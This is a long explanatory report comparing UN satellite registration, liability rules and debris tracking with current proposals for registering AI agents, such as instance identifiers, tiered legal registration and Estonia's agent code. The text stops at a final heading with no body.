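# Registering AI agents: lessons from satellite registration and debris tracking

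## Registers in orbit and the proposal to register AI agents

Governments register the objects they launch into space in national lists and in a central list at the United Nations. Registration began as a voluntary arrangement in the early 1960s, and since 1976 a treaty has required it of the States that have joined. Tracking networks compile separate lists by watching the sky, and these include many objects that no government has declared. In the past few years, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed registers for AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with limited human direction, by taking actions such as browsing, making payments or running code.

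### What is in orbit

A satellite is a machine put into orbit to do a job, such as relaying calls or photographing crops. Engineers often call it a payload because it is the rocket's cargo. A rocket consists of stages that burn out and drop away in turn, and the last stage often reaches orbit with the satellite. Once it has done its work, it is called a spent stage or rocket body, and consists of an engine and empty tanks. In its annual census of objects in orbit, the European Space Agency, ESA (2026), counts as debris any artificial object that no longer functions. This includes dead satellites, spent stages, lens covers, tools lost by astronauts, and fragments from explosions and collisions.

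ESA's figures for the end of 2025 divide up as follows.

| Type of object | Number in orbit |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other payloads, working or dead | 16,946 |
| Rocket bodies | 2,080 |
| Fragments and discarded parts linked to a payload or rocket | 14,851 |
| Unidentified | 11,087 |
| Total | 44,964 |

More than 300 launches in 2025 added over 4,000 payloads to orbit, while about 1,200 intact objects fell back into the atmosphere. ESA (2026), in figures updated on 2 November 2026, reports about 19,610 satellites in orbit, of which about 15,800 still work, and about 47,360 objects of all types that surveillance networks regularly track. For smaller debris, ESA has to rely on a statistical model, which estimates 1.5 million pieces between one and ten centimetres across and 230 million between a millimetre and a centimetre.

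### From a voluntary list to a treaty

The UN list dates from 20 December 1961, four years after the first satellite. Part B of resolution 1721, the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), called on States that launch objects into orbit to send information promptly to the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of it. Compliance was voluntary, and Di Pippo (2016), then director of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), pointed out that the resolution did not specify what type of information to send or how to send it, so States decided both for themselves. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the list at first had the modest purpose of helping the committee discuss political, legal and technical questions about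 space.

Treaties of the next decade made it more important to know which State was responsible for each object. The *Outer Space Treaty* came into force on 10 October 1967. The US State Department's official narrative of its origins, also titled *Outer Space Treaty*, classes it with the Antarctic Treaty as a "nonarmament" agreement, meant to prevent colonial rivalry in a new territory. But two of its articles also bear directly on registration. Article VII makes a launching State (broadly, any State involved in the launch) liable for damage that the object does to another State or its people. Under Article VIII, the State that has an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The treaty thus attached legal consequences to a registry without specifying how to keep one. Jakhu and Jasani (2017) note that a later convention had to fill this gap.

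Under a 1968 agreement on the rescue of astronauts and the return of fallen objects, a launching authority that wants its hardware back from abroad must first supply identifying data if asked. The General Assembly agreed the Liability Convention in 1971, and it entered into force in September 1972. Its object was prompt and full compensation for victims, according to *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a summary in the environmental-law database ECOLEX. According to UNOOSA, a launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft, so the victim need not prove fault, but it is liable for damage in space only if it was at fault. In both cases the victim must know which State to claim against, which may be hard to establish if the debris is too burnt to have a legible mark.

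The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, usually called the Registration Convention, addressed that problem. UNOOSA's page of the same title traces the negotiations back to 1962. The General Assembly adopted the text in 1974, States could sign it from 14 January 1975, and it entered into force on 15 September 1976. Its preamble states the belief that a mandatory registration system would help identify space objects and develop space law.

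The launching State first enters the object in its own national registry, then sends the UN Secretary-General a short set of facts about it, "as soon as practicable", for a central Register that anyone may consult. *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle* (Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell, 2025) explains that States that have not joined the convention can still send information voluntarily. It also describes a separate register that newcomers might confuse with this one, the International Telecommunication Union's record of radio frequencies. An operator has to file for that record through its national administration well before launch, whereas the UN Register covers the object itself and receives its information after launch.

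According to UNOOSA, the Register originally served to inform a committee, but later became a means of establishing which State bears responsibility and liability for an object.

### What States declare and what sensors record

The Register consists of declarations that governments submit and UNOOSA publishes. An object is not added merely because someone has observed it.

A tracking catalogue, unlike a register, is built from observation and doesn't need the owner's consent. ESA calls an object catalogued when a space surveillance system keeps its orbit up to date over a prolonged period, and ESA's own census draws on American and Russian data sets of this kind. Knowing what is in orbit, where it is and where it is heading is called space situational awareness. D'Amico (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, reports that the US Space Force and other bodies track and publish the orbits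 of more than 36,000 objects larger than ten centimetres, and that operators are notified of expected close approaches. Private individuals do related work. For example, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell independently maintains the largest open database of artificial space objects.

The Register lists which State is responsible for a satellite and what the satellite is for. Predicting whether the satellite will pass close to another object on a given day requires a catalogue, because the orbit declared to the Register may be months or years old.

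Registers and catalogues also fail in different ways. States have registered roughly 85% of satellites and similar craft, and radars and telescopes can still detect a satellite that a government never declares. Trackers may follow a catalogued fragment for years without being able to tell whose it was. ESA's table includes 11,087 such unidentified objects, about a quarter of the total, which ESA cannot trace to any launch. Some objects are known to exist but appear in no catalogue, such as a rocket stage that releases its satellite and then fires its engine to re-enter the atmosphere before sensors have detected it repeatedly. ESA includes these based on the mission's design and calls them "asserted" objects.

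The Registration Convention was evidently written in the expectation that declarations would not always be enough. Under Article VI, a State may ask for help if the convention's other provisions have not enabled it to identify an object that has caused damage or may be hazardous. Other parties, in particular those with "space monitoring and tracking facilities", must then help as far as is feasible. The treaty that made registration mandatory therefore also relied on observation to identify objects when registration failed to do so, but it created no tracking network and left the terms of any assistance to the States concerned.

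### What an AI agent is, and how many are in use

An AI model is a trained system that turns an input into an output, such as a question into a paragraph of text. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose model becomes more like an agent when somebody adds scaffolding, meaning standing instructions, a memory, a way of planning, and access to outside tools such as a browser or an email account. They do not regard the model on its own as an agent. They consider a system more agentic the more it acts directly in the world, in pursuit of long-range goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to proceed. A program that plans and books a holiday is therefore much more agentic than one that labels photographs.

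An instance is one running copy of an agent. A single model can underlie many products, and each product can run as many instances at once, with different users, tools and instructions. Each instance involves a developer, who builds the system, a deployer, who operates it and offers it to others, and a user, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. These can be separate parties. Chan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's systems into its own products. Agents' lifespans vary more than those of objects in orbit. A workshop proposal for agent identifiers, published by AI Frontiers, is meant to cover both agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and those that exist for 20 years.

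By late 2026 agents are in ordinary commercial use, though the evidence is rougher than ESA's. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Agents that write software are among the most common, and 31% of the larger organisations were scaling them. In a survey by Genpact, which sells technology services and so has some interest in the result, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said their organisations used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*).

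Both surveys count organisations, and neither gives the number of agents running, which would be the equivalent of ESA's 47,360 tracked objects. The nearest thing to a catalogue is probably *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used products, including their legal status, capabilities, autonomy and safety, but does not list running copies. Researchers compiled it because even basic questions, such as who is developing the most influential systems, had no clear answer.

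### What a register of agents would be for

Most current proposals address a gap in the web's infrastructure that often leaves a shop or bank unable to tell who is behind an agent's request. In July 2026 Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, joined a project to build a lasting "identity layer" for agents that would supply this information, according to Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026).

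Chan and colleagues describe several uses for agent identifiers. An identifier is a mark attached to what an agent sends out, and a register would be the list in which someone could look up the mark. The first use is accountability. If members of the public report an agent that is running financial scams, and its transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can match it to a record of the agent and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Investigators could use the same lookup after an accident to help find the cause and stop it. Regulators could also compile statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings. Businesses could refuse requests from any agent whose identifier came without assurances about, say, its security.

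These purposes require different kinds of register. For statistics, the register has to contain nearly every agent, or at least a known share of them. A shop that wants to deal only with reputable agents can use a short list, since it can turn away any agent that isn't on it. Catching the scammer is harder, because it depends on the scammer having registered, and scammers have the most reason not to.

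Legislators have begun to choose among them. Estonia's government proposes an "agent code", linked to a person and held in a shared register, so that authorities could check whom an agent acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the plan originally covered both individuals and companies and allowed several agents per person, but will now start with individuals only, with one agent each. Experts quoted in the article fear that the scheme will still create security risks and miss its goals. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. This would be closer to a short list of approved agents than to a record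 of all agents. The European Union already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but most agents probably fall outside the rule, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes its own legal scheme for AI agents.

Registering AI agents raises a privacy problem that registering satellites hardly does. Chan and colleagues warn that where agents stand in for people in daily life, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or deployers could use for surveillance. The workshop proposal at AI Frontiers tries to address this with an identifier that works something like a licence plate. A third-party registry links each agent to a legally responsible person, but the identifier does not reveal who that person is in every transaction.

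*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, based on company law, with three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Full registration adds a bond against losses and a contract for settling disputes. *AgentHub* (2025) starts from public code libraries such as npm and PyPI, from which programmers download software packages. No published proposal appears to use space registration as its model, so this report makes the comparison itself.

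## What counts as one entry

Under the Registration Convention each space object gets its own entry, but the treaty does not fully define "space object". Article I provides only that the term "includes component parts of a space object", which is circular, along with the rocket that launched it and the rocket's parts. According to *Spacecraft Satellites Space Objects*, an encyclopedia entry on space law, negotiators tried to define the term with little success, and the Liability Convention ended up with the same partial wording. The wording is useful for liability, since a State can hardly escape a claim by arguing that only a broken-off panel did the damage, but it is awkward for registration because a literal reader could demand an entry for every bolt.

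Article II lets each State decide what its national registry contains, and *The need to improve registration practices in the context of space traffic management* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) shows that practice varies. China's rules cover satellites, crewed spacecraft, probes, space stations, and launch vehicles and their parts. ESA, which registers objects in its own name, includes some rocket stages, as well as adaptors and fairings that end up in orbit. Russia registers any object that has orbited the Earth at least once or travelled further out. A Russian draft from 2017 would drop the one-orbit test and include objects of any mass, size or condition.

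In practice, the system centres on satellites. UNOOSA's searchable Online Index leaves out debris and other non-functional objects, and its registration rate of roughly 85% covers only satellites, probes, landers, crewed craft and parts of space stations. A satellite that stops working keeps its entry, and the convention requires a further notice only once the object has left orbit. If a Chinese satellite breaks up, its registrant must amend the existing entry within sixty days, so the satellite still has one entry, however many pieces it leaves.

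Catalogues give each tracked piece its own entry. ESA's *Space Environment Report* (2026) lists 5,975 payload fragments and 7,498 rocket fragments that analysts have traced to a particular break-up.

### Constellations

A constellation is a group of satellites that work together as one system. ESA uses the word for a group of at least 20 payloads with a shared objective, launched on more than two occasions over more than a year. It counts 26 constellations in low and medium orbits. *Registration of large constellations and megaconstellations* (2022), a United Nations background paper by UNOOSA's staff, found that large constellations accounted for 66% of the roughly 4,980 satellites launched from 2015 to 2021. Operators of the largest constellations launch 30 to 60 mass-produced satellites at a time. Plans filed with regulators included a single constellation of more than 300,000 satellites.

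In 2023 the chair of a UN working group on the space treaties asked States whether large constellations called for an adapted form of registration. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues advise against registering a constellation as a single entry, because the registration convention works object by object and because victims and finders need to identify individual objects for liability and salvage. They accept that an engineer could see a constellation as one interdependent "system of systems". There is also a reasonable case for adapting registration, since the satellites are nearly identical, their declared orbits are very similar, and operators will replace worn-out ones continually.

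Different States can be answerable for different satellites in a constellation, and a single entry for the group would hide those differences from claimants who need to know them. A launching State can be the one whose territory or facility the operator used, so satellites launched from different countries can have different launching States. The United Nations paper also found constellation projects that had inadvertently breached the convention's rule on choosing one State of registry because they involved several States. Salvage raises the same difficulty, since a country that finds a fallen fuel tank has to return it to the State that registered the particular satellite it came from.

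So far governments have kept a separate entry for each satellite but submitted the entries in batches. The United States, with 1,944 Starlink satellites by the end of 2021, and the United Kingdom, with 394 OneWeb satellites, began sending spreadsheets and sending them more often. By then States had registered 94% of satellites in constellations of more than 1,000 and 93% of those in constellations of 100 to 1,000, so the number of satellites had not made separate entries unworkable. However, that evidence comes almost entirely from two well-staffed governments, and the paper mentions a State that registered its other objects but not those in large constellations.

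States often don't mention in a satellite's entry that it belongs to a large constellation, so UNOOSA has to work this out from unofficial sources such as tracking websites and the press. An extra field in the registration form would fix that.

Very small objects are harder to count. In 2019 a small satellite released about 100 "sprites", which were too small to track and stayed in orbit only briefly. Nobody registered them, they appear in no reference source, and the 93% figure excludes them.

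### What a register of agents could list

Unlike a satellite, an AI agent has no physical boundary, and a register could list any of several things connected with it. For a travel company's booking assistant, the entry could be the underlying model, which may also serve thousands of other firms. It could be the product, meaning the software built on that model, or the deployment, meaning the product as the travel company has set it up, with the company's own instructions and access to its payment account. Other possible entries are a running instance, which starts when a customer opens the assistant, and any sub-agents that the instance starts, for example to compare flights or read hotel reviews. A register could also list the people and companies behind the agent, and Estonia's plan to begin with one agent per person comes close to doing so.

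*How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, opens with an imagined agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. It is unclear whether these are one agent or seventeen. The paper proposes a psychological test, which counts each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. It acknowledges that this is hard to apply, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. A court with months to hear evidence might manage such a test, but a register needs a unit that a person or program can recognise as soon as it exists.

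*Law at the Speed of AI* makes a more usable distinction between sub-agents, which usually disappear when their task is done, and copies, which persist and do their own work. It calls both "replicants", and it calls an agent together with everything acting under its authority a "collection", the nearest equivalent to a satellite constellation. A corporation has to register any subsidiary it sets up, but an agent can create replicants without anyone registering them, and the person legally responsible may not know they exist.

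### Identifiers for instances

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the most developed answer in *IDs for AI Systems*, where they attach the identifier to the instance. They define an instance as an initial user plus a history of interaction, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. They chose the instance because instances of the same system can behave differently if users instruct them differently, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up both the history of a particular Boeing 747 and information that applies to every 747.

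An ID in this scheme consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a string with two parts, the first shared by all instances of a system and the second unique to one instance. The attributes are whatever a bank, website or investigator might need to know, and their scope can vary. For example, a record of past incidents could cover one instance, one user, one version of the system when used in hospitals, or every version. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of the system's incidents, and links to the instance's "ancestors" and "descendants".

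Those links are for tracing sub-agents. Suppose a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents through several different deployers. Each sub-agent presents its ID to the telephone service, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from a sub-agent to the agent that created it, and from there to the user. The paper acknowledges that investigators could probably trace the calls to the user through internet addresses too, but more slowly.

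A deployer can generate the identifiers and keep the records itself, without a central list of instances. The proposal is for limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and its authors think services should still admit agents without IDs.

### Counting a day's entries

The size of a register depends heavily on what counts as one entry. Suppose a company runs one product for 10,000 users. Each user opens one hour-long session a day, and each session starts five sub-agents that run for the whole hour. These numbers are invented but fairly modest.

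| Unit of entry | First day | Each later day | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deployment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Company behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each user | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Session (running instance) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.65 million |
| Session and its sub-agents | 60,000 | 60,000 | 21.9 million |

UNOOSA (2026) reported a record 2,636 objects registered in 2025. The highlights of UNOOSA's annual report give the same number but call the objects satellites. If the company had to register every session and sub-agent, this one product would exceed that number of entries in a little over an hour.

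The entries would be out of date almost as soon as anyone made them, though computers could easily store a list this long. If sessions were spread evenly over the day, about 2,500 sessions and sub-agents would be running at any moment, so after a year only one entry in 8,760 would refer to something that still existed. In contrast, about three quarters of the 9,621 objects that the United States had registered by June 2024 were still in orbit, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues. Satellites stay up long enough for a registration that arrives weeks late to be useful, but an hour-long session would be over before anyone had checked its entry.

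### Attribution and risk statistics

An entry for each instance is better for attribution than an entry for the whole product. If the booking assistant floods a hotel's website with bogus reservations, a product entry tells the hotel whom to complain to, but not which of the 10,000 users' sessions made the reservations or whether somebody had hijacked that session. An instance identifier shows both, provided that the deployer has kept its logs and will share them. An entry for each user falls in between, because it identifies a person who may have had several sessions open when only one went wrong.

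Risk statistics need a different unit, because the unit determines the denominator of the rate. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in a harmful mistake. If every sub-agent has its own entry and each session therefore produces six entries, the rate becomes 1 in 60,000, though the product is no safer. A company could improve its apparent record by splitting the work among more sub-agents. Counting products is too coarse, because a product with ten users then counts as much as one with ten million.

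Orbital statistics have a similar problem, so ESA reports mass and area as well as the number of objects. Rocket bodies are under 5% of the objects in orbit but about 24% of the known mass, and mass matters because a heavy object can break into more debris. The equivalent for agents would probably be one entry per deployment, with a periodic total of its sessions, payments or other actions, so that sessions would not have to be filed individually.

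These two needs call for different units, but a register could meet both by listing deployments and requiring each deployer to issue instance identifiers and keep the logs linked to them. An investigator would then use the identifier to find the deployment's entry, and the deployer's logs to find the session. This differs from space practice, where the object identified is also the object entered in the register.

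### Copies, updates and forks

An operator who builds a second satellite to the same design still has to launch it, and others can then count it as a new object. An agent can be copied without any event like a launch. Entries for models, products and companies stay the same when an agent is copied, so they don't show how many copies are running. If the registry lists individual instances, every copy needs a new identifier.

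If a user reloads a saved session, Chan and colleagues would tentatively let it keep its old identifier, since its earlier incidents still bear on how it will behave. If a user goes back to an earlier point and continues in two directions, the session forks, and they give each branch its own identifier with a link to the common ancestor. When software combines two instances into a third, they give the third a new identifier linked to both, because the originals can keep running.

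Updates cause more problems when the register uses larger units. A developer can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, and a register of products would then combine incidents from two systems that behave differently. Under the ID scheme, the first half of the identifier changes whenever the model is replaced or fine-tuned (trained further to alter its behaviour). A register of deployments could borrow this rule and open a new, linked entry for each version. The rule would have to be enforced. As of April 2024, the authors note, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. The rule also suits long-lived agents less well. An assistant that runs for years through several changes of model has one continuous history but would go through a series of identifiers, and only the links would show that they belonged to the same assistant.

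The links are also easy to break. A user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, and the deployer won't see the connection unless it compares what its users type. The authors consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. A user can also combine instances from two deployers in a program at home, and neither deployer can detect the result. People who run agents on their own machines have no deployer to issue identifiers.

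One compromise is to require a separate entry only for copies that outlast the task they were made for, using the distinction in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Russia's one-orbit rule is a similar test of persistence. The booking assistant's 50,000 sub-agents a day would not need separate entries, while a copy left running for months would. But an agent can do damage in minutes, and a scammer who knew the threshold would shut down each copy before it needed an entry, so short-lived copies would still need identifiers that link them to a registered deployment.

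## Who must register, and who answers for the object or agent

A satellite can have ties to several countries before launch. Suppose a company in Country A owns a satellite and will operate it from there. It buys a launch from a company in Country B, whose rocket takes off from a spaceport in Country C. The space treaties give these countries different duties, only some of which depend on registration.

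### From several launching States to one State of registry

The governments first have to work out which of them are launching States. Under the Registration Convention, a launching State is any State that launches the object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for the launch. Country C qualifies because of its spaceport. A and B are less clear, since the definition refers to a State that launches or procures the launch, and here private companies did both. Some governments have settled this in national law by including launches that their companies carry out or arrange abroad. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study based on interviews and questionnaires with 46 governments and ESA, found a consensus that every State involved in a launch automatically becomes a launching State. Participants from Spanish-speaking countries noticed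 that the Spanish text uses "promueva" (promotes) where the English uses "procures", which could make more countries launching States.

Article II of the convention then requires the launching States to decide together which of them will register the object. For missions with several partners, these talks can begin years before launch, and one government requires an exchange of letters between foreign ministries. Countries that regularly launch satellites for one another may have a standing agreement. When many small satellites share a rocket, each is usually registered by the State whose company or university bought its launch. Only one State is meant to register each object, although France and Germany both registered the two Symphonie satellites, a joint project of the 1970s.

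Suppose the three countries choose A to register the satellite. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, A keeps jurisdiction and control over the satellite while it is in space. Jurisdiction means that A's laws apply to the satellite and A's courts and regulators can deal with what happens on it. Control means legal authority over the satellite, even though the company's engineers send the commands. Registration doesn't make A the owner. The Registration Convention lets the launching States agree separately on jurisdiction and control.

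### Liability and supervision

Launching States are liable whether or not anyone registers the satellite. Under the Liability Convention, States that launch an object jointly are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the full sum from any one of them. If a fuel tank from the satellite falls on a house in another country ten years after launch, that country could claim full compensation from State C, which only provided the spaceport. C could then ask the other launching States, A and B, to contribute. The three can agree in advance how to split the cost, but their agreement doesn't limit what the victim may claim from each.

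Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also makes States internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the "appropriate" State to authorise and continually supervise each company's activities. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", but governments generally go by the company's nationality or the place it operates from. They authorise and supervise companies mainly through licences. Nearly two thirds of the participants in UNOOSA's study had national space laws, and common conditions for a licence included sound finances, insurance and a plan to limit debris. Some governments waive the insurance requirement for CubeSats, which are small satellites built to a standard size.

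The duties can fall to different countries if Country A's company later sells the satellite to a company in Country D, which then operates it.

| Legal role | What follows from it | At launch | After the sale to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching State | Liability for damage | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| State of registry | Jurisdiction and control | A | Still A, on a strict reading |
| State responsible for the operator | Authorisation and supervision | A | D |

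After the sale, D supervises the people who fly the satellite, A has legal authority over the satellite, and D isn't liable as a launching State if the satellite hits something.

### The joystick test

The convention doesn't tell launching States how to choose which of them registers a satellite, so many governments look at who controls it. Some officials describe this control as having your "hands on the joystick". One government used to assign registration to the State that steered the satellite, but then changed its law to favour the State with authority over whoever steers it. An official described this to UNOOSA as a move from a technical criterion to a legal one.

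The change matters if, for example, A's company hires a contractor in another country to send commands to the satellite. Under the old test, the contractor's country should register the satellite, though it may have no power over the company's decisions. Under the new test, A should register it if A's regulator can order the company to move the satellite or switch it off. That is probably the better result, because the State of registry needs someone it can give orders to.

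Governments also consider who licensed the activity, who owns or paid for the satellite, and who can supervise the operator over time. Ownership and effective control were among the most common criteria, but they can conflict. One official said that ownership was irrelevant under national law because a satellite can be sold without a change in who controls it. The choice is harder when a company is multinational or moves its headquarters after launch. Governments then negotiate, and several admitted that their approach was ad hoc.

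### Orphan satellites and supplementary registers

An orphan satellite is one for which no State accepts responsibility. This may happen because each government expects another to register it, or because the operator's home State hasn't joined the convention and declines to register voluntarily. Some governments left student satellites unregistered because they were educational. Newer space countries may not realise the consequences of one of their universities launching from abroad, and a launch State may struggle even to find the right official to ask.

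To prevent this, some countries with launch sites have reluctantly registered foreign satellites, which participants called "a registration of last resort". Registering adds no new liability for damage, because the country is already liable as a launching State, but it gives the country jurisdiction over a satellite whose operator it may be unable to supervise in practice. Countries with launch sites therefore prefer the operator's country to register the satellite, and some launch providers won't launch until a State has been named to do so.

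A supplementary register is a separate national list of satellites that a country has some connection to but isn't the State of registry for. A country with a spaceport can use one to record what was launched from its territory. Another might list a satellite that a local company operates, even though the country had no part in the launch. In a third case, described by UNOOSA, a company in one country buys a satellite but the seller's country continues to operate it and keeps it on a supplementary list. Most participants hadn't heard of such registers, though several were considering them.

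These lists help a government keep track of the objects it has a stake in, but they probably don't give it jurisdiction under Article VIII, which depends on an object being listed in the registry that makes a country the State of registry. They also show that one official list can't easily record both a legal status that only one State may hold and every other connection that might matter.

### Sales in orbit

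The convention defines the State of registry as a launching State, and a country can't become a launching State after the launch. If D had no part in launching the satellite, then on a strict reading D can never register it, even if its company takes it over completely. Several governments told UNOOSA that the treaties were written without this case in mind.

Some States follow the strict reading and refuse to register satellites that their companies buy in orbit. The seller's State then remains the State of registry and keeps legal authority over the satellite, though it may no longer supervise the operator. One government accepts international responsibility under Article VI for satellites that its companies operate, but won't act as State of registry because it didn't launch them. The Netherlands took a similar position on satellites owned by New Skies, a company based there, and denied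 that it was their State of registry.

Other governments allow the entry to move to another State's registry. The United Kingdom's registration of the television satellite Marcopolo 1 passed to Sweden in 1999, after a Swedish company had bought the satellite. One government removes its entry only after the seller obtains a letter from the buyer promising that the buyer's State will register the satellite and that the UN will be told of the change. Another stressed that the full history of such a satellite's registration should be kept. But governments don't always hear of a sale from the companies involved. One State of registry learned of a transfer that neither company had mentioned and had to open talks about what to do next.

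Moving entries is sensible, though it fits the treaty's wording poorly. It keeps legal authority close to practical control, and the buyer's letter prevents a period in which nobody is responsible. But moving an entry can't relieve the original launching States of liability, so they may still have to pay for mistakes by an operator they have never dealt with.

### The chain behind an agent

The parties behind an AI agent are companies and people instead of States, and no treaty assigns them roles. Besides the developer, deployer and user, there is usually a host, whose computers the agent runs on, and a counterparty, the person or business it deals with. For the travel company's booking assistant, the roles are filled roughly as follows.

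| Party | In the example | What it can change or stop | Nearest equivalent in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that built the assistant | How it behaves for every customer | Satellite manufacturer |
| Deployer | The travel company | Its instructions, tools and access to payments | Satellite operator |
| User | The traveller | The task and any permissions granted | Customer of a satellite service |
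| Host | A cloud-computing company | Whether it runs at all | Launch site, loosely |
| Counterparty | A hotel | Whether to deal with it | Another operator, or a victim |

Of the parties involved with an AI agent, the developer fits the space regime least well. A country doesn't become a launching State just because a factory there built the satellite, and the manufacturer can seldom redesign it after launch. An AI developer may be able to change the agent's behaviour every week, and may be the only party able to fix a fault that affects thousands of deployers. A registration rule that copied the space regime would therefore leave out the developer, whom investigators often need.

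The joystick test also works badly for agents. The traveller chooses the destination, but the software decides which websites to visit and in what order, so nobody is steering in the usual sense. Authority over the operator is a more useful test. The travel company can limit what the assistant may spend, withdraw its access to the payment account and shut it down. The deployer is therefore the natural registrant for a service offered to the public. Someone who runs an agent at home is both deployer and user, and would have to register it themselves if the law required registration.

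Agents can be left with no one in charge of them more easily than satellites can. An employee might connect an agent to company systems and then leave, or a deployer might go out of business while a copy keeps running elsewhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* asserts that agents are now in use without approval inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. It argues that directors may still be responsible, because they have a duty to inform themselves about the company's affairs.

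A host could register an agent when no one else does, as countries with launch sites sometimes do for satellites. The host can contact the account holder and cut off the agent's computing power, but it may know very little about what the agent was for. This arrangement would also work poorly for an agent on a private machine, where the host and the missing deployer may be the same person.

### Estonia's agent code

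Estonia's proposal focuses on the user. It builds on the *isikukood*, an eleven-digit personal code that every resident has. Banks, pharmacies and government registries file their records under this code (Ilves, 2026, *Built for Delegation*). The code isn't secret, so to log in or sign a document, a person also needs an identity card or phone app with its PIN.

Estonians already use these codes to let others act for them. An accountant can file a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. This permission, called a mandate, links the giver's code to the recipient's. The tax office's system then shows that she isn't the owner, what she may do, and when her authority expires. An AI agent that does the same work through the owner's login has no code of its own, so the system can't distinguish it from the owner.

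The first official plan was broad. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), published on 17 June, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes". The codes would let agents act for people, companies or other organisations within limits that others could check. One agent might be allowed only to view data, while another could prepare a document or draw up payments below a set amount. Users would no longer have to give an AI assistant permission to do everything they can do themselves.

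In August, Ilves, writing in a personal capacity, described a design in which each person could request a second code in the same format as their own but from a different series, probably beginning with 9. A separate register would link the second code to its owner. Mandates would attach to this code, which would stand for the person's machine identity rather than any particular piece of software, so the owner could replace an agent or run dozens under the same code. Each instance wouldn't have to be registered, but the code alone wouldn't show which of the owner's agents had acted.

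The government then narrowed the plan to one agent per individual and, according to Daily Baltic, will see how that works before going further. The limit simplifies the trial, but it leaves out companies, which are likely to need formal delegation most, and people who use different agents for their email and their bank account. How much the limit matters depends on whether "one agent" means one program or, as in Ilves's design, one linked code that several programs can share.

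The authorities allowed only twelve days for official comment on the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Practitioners, lawyers and public bodies criticised the draft. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry had approved it by the deadline and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

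Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent eleven pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said registering an agent wouldn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents that was about as strong as a national identity card. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if users gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection.

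The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and wouldn't give agents identities of their own. This is less than the "digital identities for AI agents" announced in June. Her reply addresses the fear that Estonia is about to recognise software as a legal person, but not Ansper's objection, because a service still has to verify that the software presenting a code is entitled to use it.

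The bill the cabinet approved on 12 November would amend the Public Information Act, Teige reports. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) describes the bill as meant to show whether a person or an agent carried out an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a publicity stunt. A bill the cabinet approves must pass parliament, the Riigikogu, before it becomes law.

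Even if the security is sound, the code leads an investigator to the user, who may be the person least able to explain what went wrong. If a faulty update makes a thousand people's agents submit incorrect tax returns, the register would identify the thousand taxpayers but not necessarily the developer of those agents. Each entry would also need to record the agent's developer and deployer.

### An identifier for organisations

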